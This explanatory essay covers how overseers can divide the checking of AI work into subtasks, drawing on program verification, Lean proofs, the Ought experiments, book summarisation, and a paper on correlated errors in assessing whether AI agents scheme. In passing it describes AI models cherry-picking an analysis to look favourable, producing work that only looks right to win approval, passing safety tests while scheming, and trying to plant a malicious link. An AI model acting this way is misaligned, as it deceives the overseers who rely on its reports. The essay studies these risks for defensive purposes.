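An overseer who wants to divide the checking among several people might follow the stages of the analysis.

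| Subtask | What its checker must know |
|---|---|
| Load the data | How the file records relapses and pills, and which of these records the exclusion rule needs |
| Exclude patients | How the file records pills, the exclusion rule and the reasons for it |
| Fit the statistical model | How the file records relapses, the exclusion rule, and how to allow for the missing patients |
| Interpret the result | The exclusion rule, what the statistical model estimates and how uncertain the estimate is |

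All four checkers need to know the exclusion rule, and three need to know how the file records things. Parnas found this weakness in programs divided by stages. The overseer could instead give each decision to one checker and let the others rely only on that checker's stated result.

| Subtask | What its checker must know | What the other subtasks receive |
|---|---|---|
| What do the records mean? | The file's codes and the definition of a relapse | A plain table of each patient's group, pills taken and relapses |
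| Which patients should count? | The plain table, the trial's plan and the reasons for excluding people | A list of patients, and a sentence on whom it covers |
| How do the groups compare? | The plain table, the list and the statistics | 20% fewer relapses, with a likely range of 13% to 26% |
| What can the report conclude? | The sentence on whom the list covers, and the estimate with its range | The wording of the conclusion |

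Context dependence is now much lower. Only one checker has to decide whether the exclusion rule is reasonable, and that checker can be someone who understands drug trials. The sentence saying whom the list covers is still essential, because without it the last checker might approve "the drug reduces relapses by 20%" even though the comparison includes only people who kept taking their pills.

The result is as sensitive to the exclusion rule as before, since a different rule would still turn 20% into 4%. But the overseer can now see that one subtask deserves most of her attention, if she knows how heavily the result depends on it. She might find that out by asking for the same comparison with everyone included.

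The second division also has a drawback. When four people knew the exclusion rule, any of them could have objected to it. Now a statistician who would have asked why a fifth of the patients were missing receives only a list and has no reason to ask. This is a small example of Byrnes's objection. If the one person who sees the rule shares the model's belief that it is standard practice, the overseer will accept the wrong conclusion even if the other three checkers do their jobs perfectly.

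### Where the likeness ends

A programmer can run a module and see what it does. Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had another program, already tested on several million cases, that supplied the right results. The overseer of the drug trial can also repeat the comparison of the two groups, but she has nothing to run that would show whether it was right to exclude people who stopped taking their pills. Tests also miss faults. Each of the 27 student programs had passed 200 random tests before a million more exposed their shared failures.

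Designers also divide programs mainly to make later changes easier. This is still true of software made from AI models. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that half of the 106 studies it reviewed considered modularity, which it defines as the ability to keep a change within one component. An overseer, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe an answer, and may use it only once. Parnas could safely hide how his program stored its text, but the details behind an answer are often the evidence for it, so hiding them can remove the overseer's reason to believe it.

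Finally, classic design advice assumes that programmers make honest mistakes. A model trained to win approval may produce parts that look right whether or not they are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, describes one of its aims as breaking a model into "pieces that can't conspire against you". It warns against examining a neural network one neuron at a time, because deception lies in how the components interact, even if no single neuron can be deceptive. In the drug trial, the model might have tried a dozen exclusion rules and kept the one that made the drug look best. The person checking the rule would see a familiar cut-off of 80%, and the person checking the comparison would see correct arithmetic, but neither would see the other eleven attempts.

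## When do correct parts add up to a correct whole?

An overseer can reach a wrong conclusion even if nobody is hiding anything and every checker does their job. In the shop, the weighing module and the delivery module may both pass their checks while nobody counts the packaging. Computer scientists who prove programs correct have worked out the conditions under which separate checks show that the whole is correct.

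### Stating what each part needs

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a piece of a program by its precondition, which must be true before it runs, and by what will then be true when it finishes, which programmers now call its postcondition. He wrote this as

*P* {*Q*} *R*

where *Q* is the piece of program, *P* the precondition and *R* the postcondition. The delivery module's precondition might be that the weight is in kilograms and includes the packaging, and its postcondition that the price is what the courier charges. Someone can check this claim without seeing the rest of the shop. They don't need to know whether the weight really includes the packaging, because the claim covers only the cases in which it does.

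Hoare's rule of composition says that if *P* {*Q*₁} *R*₁ and *R*₁ {*Q*₂} *R* both hold, and *P* is true before *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ run in sequence, then *R* is true when they finish. The postcondition of the first piece has to guarantee the precondition of the second. If the weighing module guarantees only a weight in kilograms, its postcondition doesn't meet the next module's precondition, and an overseer can see this without reading any code.

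A local check can also cover a process of any length. Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder *r* equal to *x* and a quotient *q* of 0. As long as *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. To divide 17 by 5, it goes through remainders of 17, 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient rises from 0 to 3. At every stage, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. The checker only has to show that this equation is true at the start and that one round of subtraction keeps it true, however many rounds there are. But Hoare's proof doesn't show that the program stops. The proof still holds when *y* is 0, even though the program then subtracts 0 forever.

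Once someone has proved such a claim about a module, others can rely on the claim without reading the code, and can replace the module with any other that satisfies the same claim. But Hoare's rules assume that computing a value has no side effects, meaning it changes nothing else. The module from Stevens and colleagues that alternately returns zero and one breaks this assumption.

### When two parts rely on each other

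Parts that run at the same time often depend on each other. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a checker shows that each part does its job, assuming that the others do too. *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*, a tutorial, uses this method to divide the verification of a three-stage processor into three subtasks, one for each stage.

Proving that each part works if the other does is not enough to prove that the whole works. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of two programs that share the numbers *x* and *y*, both of which start at 0. One program waits until *y* is 1 and then sets *x* to 1. The other waits until *x* is 1 and then sets *y* to 1. If *y* eventually becomes 1, so does *x*, and if *x* does, so does *y*. Both claims are true, but neither number ever changes, because each program is waiting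 for the other. Two departments can make the same mistake if each approves a plan because it assumes the other has examined it.

One repair is to order the claims so that the second relies on the first but not the reverse. This is sometimes impossible. Rushby describes a network of computers that need to know which of them are working in order to agree on the time, and need to agree on the time in order to know which are working. But each round of one task depends only on the previous round of the other, so the claims can be ordered by time. A rule by Ken McMillan uses this kind of ordering. The checker shows that each part behaves correctly at any given step if the other has behaved correctly at every earlier step. There can then be no first failure, because both parts would have behaved correctly at every step before it. The rule doesn't apply to the two waiting programs, because each is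 required only to act "eventually", not by any particular step.

Rushby used a theorem-proving program to prove McMillan's rule sound, but some correct systems cannot be verified with the rule. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) derived a circular rule without this limitation. Their rule requires extra statements, but these need only concern the interface between the parts, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants to avoid looking inside the parts.

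Engineers can still go wrong when they apply such rules. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, describes a chip in which module A sends packets of data to module B, which can hold eight. A must not send more than B can hold, and B must not report removing a packet when it has none. A counter tracks how many packets B holds. When the engineers check B, they assume that A never lets the count exceed eight. Suppose B wrongly reports a removal when it is empty. The counter cannot show a negative number, so it jumps from 0 to 15, which breaks the assumption. Some checking tools discard any run that cannot continue without breaking an assumption, so they would discard the runs that reveal the fault and report that B is correct. The engineers can avoid this by rewording the assumption about A as "when the counter shows eight, A sends nothing", which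 a count of 15 does not break.

### What a part leaves alone

A checker also has to know what a part does not change. In *Separation Logic*, Reynolds (2002) considers a command that stores the number 4 at memory address *x*. If address *y* held 3 beforehand, it still does unless *x* and *y* are two names for the same address, in which case it now holds 4.

Separation logic deals with this by adding a symbol, ∗, that means "and separately". The statement *p* ∗ *r* is true if the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with *p* true of one and *r* true of the other. Peter O'Hearn's frame rule then allows the following step:

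from {*p*} *c* {*q*}, infer {*p* ∗ *r*} *c* {*q* ∗ *r*}

as long as the command *c* changes none of the variables mentioned in *r*. In the example, *p* is that address *x* holds some number, *q* is that it holds 4, and *r* is that *y* holds 3. If *x* and *y* are separate, *y* still holds 3 afterwards. Whoever checks a command therefore has to think only about the memory it uses, which O'Hearn calls its footprint.

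O'Hearn (2019), in a later article also called *Separation Logic*, applies the frame rule to a program that deletes a branching structure by removing the left branch, then the right branch, then the point where they meet. The program's description covers only that structure, and the rule guarantees that removing the left branch does not disturb the right one. Infer, a tool based on this logic, catches thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reaches users.

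In ordinary documents, correct parts don't guarantee a correct whole. Suppose a supplier wants more time to deliver, and its lawyer changes the contract's definition of "the Period" from 30 days to 60. Someone who reads the delivery clause can confirm that the change works. But if the refund clause uses the same definition, customers now have 60 days to return the goods. The person who checked the delivery clause made no mistake, and an overseer will find the problem only by looking for every other use of the term.

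### Proofs that a simple program can check

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case, in which the overseer can be far less capable than whoever did the work. People or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language called Lean, and a program called the kernel checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to build statements in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel couldn't discover an interesting proof, but it only has to check the proofs it is given. Once it has checked a lemma, or intermediate result, later steps can use the lemma's exact statement without rechecking its proof. Every term has an explicit definition, so the check doesn't depend on unstated context.

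In November 2026, a small program checked a proof that few mathematicians could have judged quickly. A research version of Anthropic's Claude had proved that VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that the model wrote a 70-page paper and a Lean version of about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Lean verified the proof before any mathematician had gone through it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours after Claude's.

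People still have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but that can be a small job. OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten mathematical results included a list of the main theorems in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking whether these theorems match the accompanying papers has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

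The kernel does not check whether a statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The author left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, anyone can prove that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

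VP ≠ VNP shows how much can depend on a theorem's wording. The usual example of a hard formula is the permanent, which is the determinant of a table of numbers without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, as 新智元 points out, minus signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy too. A theorem that the permanent is hard in every number system would therefore be false. A theorem about ordinary numbers alone would be narrower than the title of Claude's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", and mathematicians need a different formula for the remaining cases. Someone has to read the Lean statement to see which version it contains.

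Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, says that a check means something only if the formal statement matches the intended one. Authors can also weaken a proof by adding axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or by skipping a step with the command "sorry". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to have Lean list the axioms a proof uses and to accept only the three standard ones. A tool called Comparator automates this. The person who wants the proof puts the statement in one file, and the author puts the proof in another. According to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator confirms that the second file proves the same statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, explains how to add a second kernel in case the first has a bug.

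People can describe a result inaccurately even when its formal statement is good. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with a full Lean version in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) reported that the published result was narrower than the one announced. An overseer who relied on the announcement would have believed more than Lean had checked.

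### How errors add up

Most work that an overseer has to judge can't be stated exactly enough for a proof kernel to check, so some of its parts will be wrong. Suppose a task has 20 subtasks, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the answer is right only if all of them are. If the errors are independent, the answer has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of being right. The same calculation explains why Tempus, the watchmaker in Herbert Simon's parable, finished so few watches that he lost his shop.

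Now suppose someone checks each subtask, catches 90% of the errors and has them corrected. The chance of an error in a subtask falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 0.998²⁰, or 96%.

| Number of subtasks | Chance that all are right, unchecked | Chance that all are right, with 90% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 14% |

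To get back to 96% with 1,000 subtasks, the check would have to catch 99.8% of the errors. Dividing a task more finely therefore helps only if it also makes the subtasks easier to do or check. This calculation underestimates the chance of a correct whole for tasks with low sensitivity, which can absorb small errors, and overestimates it if the checker tends to miss the errors that the model tends to make.

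### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far dividing a task into tiny steps could go. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution had usually failed with more than five or six discs.

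Meyerson and colleagues made a separate model call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the discs, and returned the next move and the new positions. This interface is narrow but sufficient, because the correct next move does not depend on anything earlier. In Hoare's terms, if the positions are right before a call and the call makes the right move, the positions are right for the next call.

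For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a lead of *k* votes with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a two-vote lead before accepting each move raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%.

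The approximate cost of the whole run is

*c s k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of one move, *s* the number of moves and *m* the number of moves in each call. The lead *k* has to grow only with the logarithm of *s*, so with one move per call the cost rises little faster than the length of the task. But it rises exponentially with *m*, because two votes agree only if they match on every move in the call. With one error per 1,000 moves, calls of 10,000 moves each would make the run cost more than 10,000 times as much.

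The system also discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without errors using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The result supports dividing a task into parts that each have one purpose and a simple interface. Meyerson and colleagues compare their method to dividing software into small services.

However, the researchers supplied both the decomposition and the strategy, and every move had exactly one right answer, so the votes could be compared character by character. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to divide the problem. They solved all the problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which tasks divide well enough for such methods to work.

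Voting depends on errors being at least partly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the model got both its first and second attempts at the same move wrong more often than chance would predict, at least before the researchers discarded the suspicious answers. One move took 18 votes. In examples of the wrong answers to that move, the model mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one. The right answer still won, but if a model is right only 40% of the time on some step, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. By the formula above, it wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% when the required lead is ten.

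### When the parts fail together

Independence matters even more when an overseer believes a conclusion because many findings support it. Suppose there are ten such findings and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Now suppose each finding still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least one in 20.

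The chance that all ten are *right* also goes up, from 35% to 55%, because the errors tend to occur together. Shared error can help when every part must be right, as in a long calculation, but it is dangerous when the overseer treats the number of findings as a reason for confidence.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this problem could undermine a leading plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps to establish whether the next is safe to use. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but think the assessment could still be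 badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely put an agent in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers to tests of honesty. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Scientists have often made such judgements badly. For example, 19th-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until further experiments and theory corrected them. With an advanced AI, the correction might come only after people had started using it.

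Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Some will be mistakes that a person would seldom make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents that share training data or weights may also make the same mistakes. They can produce more research than anyone has time to review, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

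#### Subtasks that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to solving this by dividing the assessment into subtasks. The first is that some subtasks will be fuzzy too. Suppose researchers ran an experiment on a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The overseer may have to judge how relevant that experiment is to whether the next agent, a different model, is scheming. Experts may disagree, and if the overseer gets the answer wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong as well. Methods such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly.

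Bowkis and colleagues say that decomposition still helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

#### Answers that are uncertain for the same reason

The second obstacle is recombining the parts. In debate, where two AI models argue in front of a judge, the parts form a deductive argument, so if they are all true, the conclusion must be true. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and there is no simple rule for combining them if they are uncertain for related reasons. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next agent is not scheming but rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

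Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a one in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the overseer should put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is now 4.8%, nearly 50 times higher. Passing the tests in another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

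As with other shared errors, counting references between the papers would not reveal the problem. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal it either. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are unrelated when taken in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. The formula that Hossain and colleagues used to count independent judges uses correlations between pairs, so it would miss this kind of dependence. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't do so would fail at once.

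The argument is theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly errors in alignment research are correlated. The trial runs on the Towers of Hanoi suggest that errors on mechanical steps can be nearly independent. Hossain and colleagues found that their AI judges often made the same mistakes, and this result is probably a better guide to tasks that need judgement.

#### Proposed remedies

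Bowkis and colleagues suggest combining evidence the way safety engineers do, with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other. This should work for dependencies that someone has recognised. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, since this requires the same skill as combining related findings.

An agent could also periodically condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the new work would be scored on how well it succeeded. People would then have less to read and fewer findings to combine. However, if the original papers shared a false assumption, a summary that repeated it might score very well. Asking an agent to pick out the most important papers has a similar weakness, because the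 overseer has to trust its choice.

Other proposals include interfaces that require agents to point out their important decisions and panels of experts who review each other's judgements, although Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They recommend trying new methods on questions that experts can answer but the overseers cannot, so that researchers can check the overseers' answers. One team could also instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Researchers could train agents on tasks that are easier to judge, but they would still need a way to tell whether what the agents learned carries over to tasks that are harder to judge.

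A simpler approach, if the overseer knows about a shared assumption, is to treat it as an unwritten precondition and check it in a separate subtask. In the ten-paper example, she would ask one person whether the theory of agents' behaviour is right and make every finding explicitly conditional on the answer. The risk would still be 5% until that person learned something new, but she would no longer mistake the ten papers for ten independent pieces of evidence.

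## Can people judge one piece without seeing the rest?

An overseer can ask one person to check a shared assumption only if that person can judge it without the rest of the evidence. Since 2018, researchers have been testing how people handle isolated pieces of work. In the earliest experiments, people filled every role because language models could not yet reason about open-ended questions.

### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

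In late 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve puzzles in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left, passing their code and notes to someone else, usually a stranger. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They spent about 47 hours and solved four puzzles. One person working alone would probably have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for such a puzzle, so 47 hours should have been enough for at least 31 of them. But nobody ran a proper comparison, and this rough one is biased against the relay. Fifteen puzzles had fewer than five attempts, which means at most 40 minutes of work each. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles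 alone either, and most were new to working this way.

Participants found it hard to pass on an understanding of the problem. One described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a small, self-contained task that needed no knowledge of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding mistakes was even harder. In the longest relay, which had 41 people, one faulty line of code survived to the end because finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program in ten minutes. Ought noted that groups did better when people spent part of their turn preparing for the next person by tidying the notes, writing tests for finished parts and listing what to do next.

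A relay tests factored cognition only loosely, because each person inherits the whole problem instead of a separate sub-question. In the same months, Ought also tried trees of sub-questions, using reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Groups of seven to ten people worked for an hour at a time, and each person usually had 90 seconds per sub-question. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limit seemed to make the task needlessly hard, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

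### Questioning two experts when one is lying

In 2019, Ought switched from having people do tasks in pieces to having them check answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that even moderately interesting tasks had needed enormous trees of sub-questions and that an answer is often easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, much less than a review. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also got an honest and a dishonest answer, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions. The experts could not misquote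 the review, so the judges could trust the quotations.

One of these trees went on for more than two months without producing an answer, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore only one branch and concede the rest. It had also hoped that people trying to win would find good ways of dividing questions, but they instead came up with tactics that depended on the rules of the game or on music reviews. Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question and let the dishonest expert win. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

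### Judging an argument about a film one step at a time

One tactic from the album experiments was to have the experts write out the whole argument in advance, so that nobody had to wait while it was built. Ought tested a version of this in an experiment published in January 2020, using 49 arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then had to support the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, and support each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert completed this "claim tree" by adding quotations meant to undermine each step.

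Each judgement covered a single step. Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. Judges made 2,722 judgements in total, including some on two simpler versions of each tree. One version had the claim alone (depth 0), and the other had the claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees had depth 2.

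Ought combined the judgements with a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in the tree passed. This suits a cautious overseer, because an argument that leads from genuine quotations to a false conclusion must have a bad step somewhere. But the rule can also reject many good arguments. If judges wrongly reject one valid step in ten, an argument with four valid steps has a 66% chance of being accepted, and these trees had 4.2 steps on average.

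Judges often disagreed widely about a step, so Ought needed a rule for when a step passed. It ranked the estimates for each step from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen percentile, and passed the step if that estimate was above a chosen threshold. Choosing the 1st percentile more or less gives the most doubtful judge a veto. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

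| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, but Ought picked that row's settings after seeing the results, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. The last two rows use settings that someone might reasonably have picked in advance, and their results are not much better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51% of the time.

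Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false, so the arguments did carry some information. It is less clear whether dividing the arguments into more steps helped. With the same kind of fitting, the depth-1 trees reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, and Ought could not say whether the difference from depth 2 was real. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read, which should have given them an advantage. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and wrote claims to suit trees of this size.

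#### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought looked into what caused the errors under the third setting in the table. There were nine false positives, or false claims that the method accepted, and most had several causes.

In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Judges found this convincing, but the subclaims do not show that the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation could show that evidence was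 missing.

Eight of the nine also had steps that asked too much of the judge, such as weighing fine points of wording against a rebuttal. Three had quotations that were ambiguous or figurative. For example, one claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature. Elsewhere the review makes it clear that they are adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought described such cases with a pair of inequalities:

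*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Here *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Someone who has seen only the quotation would give the claim a probability above 60%, but someone who has read the whole review would put it below 10%. This difference shows how much the claim depends on context. A judge who has seen only the quotation can reasonably accept such a claim.

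The formula also shows roughly how strong a rebuttal has to be. A fall from 60% to 10% takes the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against it, so the missing text has to shift the odds against the claim by a factor of at least 13.5. The second expert had about 200 characters to convey this evidence. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but sometimes the evidence was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters.

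#### Why judges rejected true claims

The method also rejected 12 true claims (false negatives). In eight of these, the expert who built the tree had made a mistake, such as writing a subclaim more specific than its evidence. In five, it was unclear whether the main claim was true.

Six involved evidence that was too indirect to quote. One film review describes the heroine's run of bad luck, including an old racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole leaves a good impression of the film, but no single sentence would do much to persuade a judge. Ought expected bigger trees to help, and also proposed simpler steps, which would also add steps. But under the weakest-link rule, every additional step is another chance to reject a true claim.

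### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI tried the idea on a larger scale, with a model doing the work and people supervising it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at once. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a novel and about another hour to summarise it, but less than a fiftieth of that time to judge or summarise one piece.

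A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, at natural breaks such as blank lines where possible, but without regard to the story. The model summarised each passage, using as context as many summaries of the preceding passages as would fit in its input. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This was repeated until there was one summary of the book, usually after three rounds of joining.

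Wu and colleagues' labellers supervised the model by either writing a summary for it to imitate or choosing the better of two it had written. They judged a summary only against the text the model had worked from. For a summary of a passage, that text came from the book itself. For higher-level summaries, it was a set of other summaries, which labellers were supposed to treat as correct even if one was wrong.

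Wu and colleagues tested the finished summaries on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two labellers read each book in full and rated its summaries from one to seven. The best model got a six for just over 5% of its summaries and a five for just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same marks, but the model's were much worse on average. The ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than those for any of the smaller tasks, so an overseer who had seen only the ratings of the pieces would have expected a better summary of the book.

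The model made some errors because it read a passage without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In other cases, the model left out details because they did not yet matter. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the end of the book. A main theme, such as love or resentment, can build up through hints that are each too small for a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

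Tony Hoare's rule of composition is meant to catch failures like these omissions. The next step needs a summary that contains everything important to the book, and a good summary of the passage may not. Nobody can tell from the passage alone what is important to the book. Moving the cuts between passages also changed the final summary considerably.

Wu and colleagues thought labellers might have caught more of these errors if they could have gone back to the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided not to allow this because the models could not have done the same, and because it would have made the labellers' job harder.

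### Dividing a question between a person and a model

By 2026, models could divide questions themselves and answer most of the pieces. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. The model, GPT-5-mini, broke each question into an average of nine subtasks and answered them all. It then gave a person the roughly one-fifth of subtasks it was least sure of, and combined the answers. Participants could see the original question and the model's other answers, so the experiment tests whether dividing a question helps people, not whether they can work in isolation.

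The researchers tried this on questions that the model found hard. Participants working alone got 35.2% of the 122 test questions right by majority vote, and the model alone got 37.7%. With subtasks, the figure was 29.5%. Results varied greatly by question type.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | People with subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
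| Comprehension of long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles and other reasoning | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Is this AI assistant behaving suspiciously? | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

The samples are tiny (the 18% for specialist questions is two right answers out of 11), but some of the differences have plausible explanations. A question that depends on a chain of facts is easy to divide. To find out who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, someone can look up the year and then the election, and only the year has to pass from one step to the next. People did almost half of the subtasks in these questions. They did almost none for the long stories, so the improvement there probably shows only that the model read the stories better than they did.

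The science questions often required people to consider several technical constraints at once, and the participants were not scientists. On some of these questions, the model had very high confidence in every sub-answer and requested no help, but the final answer was wrong.

The questions about suspicious behaviour failed for a different reason. In one, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the task into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Excluding the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour, people did slightly better with subtasks (34%) than without (32%).

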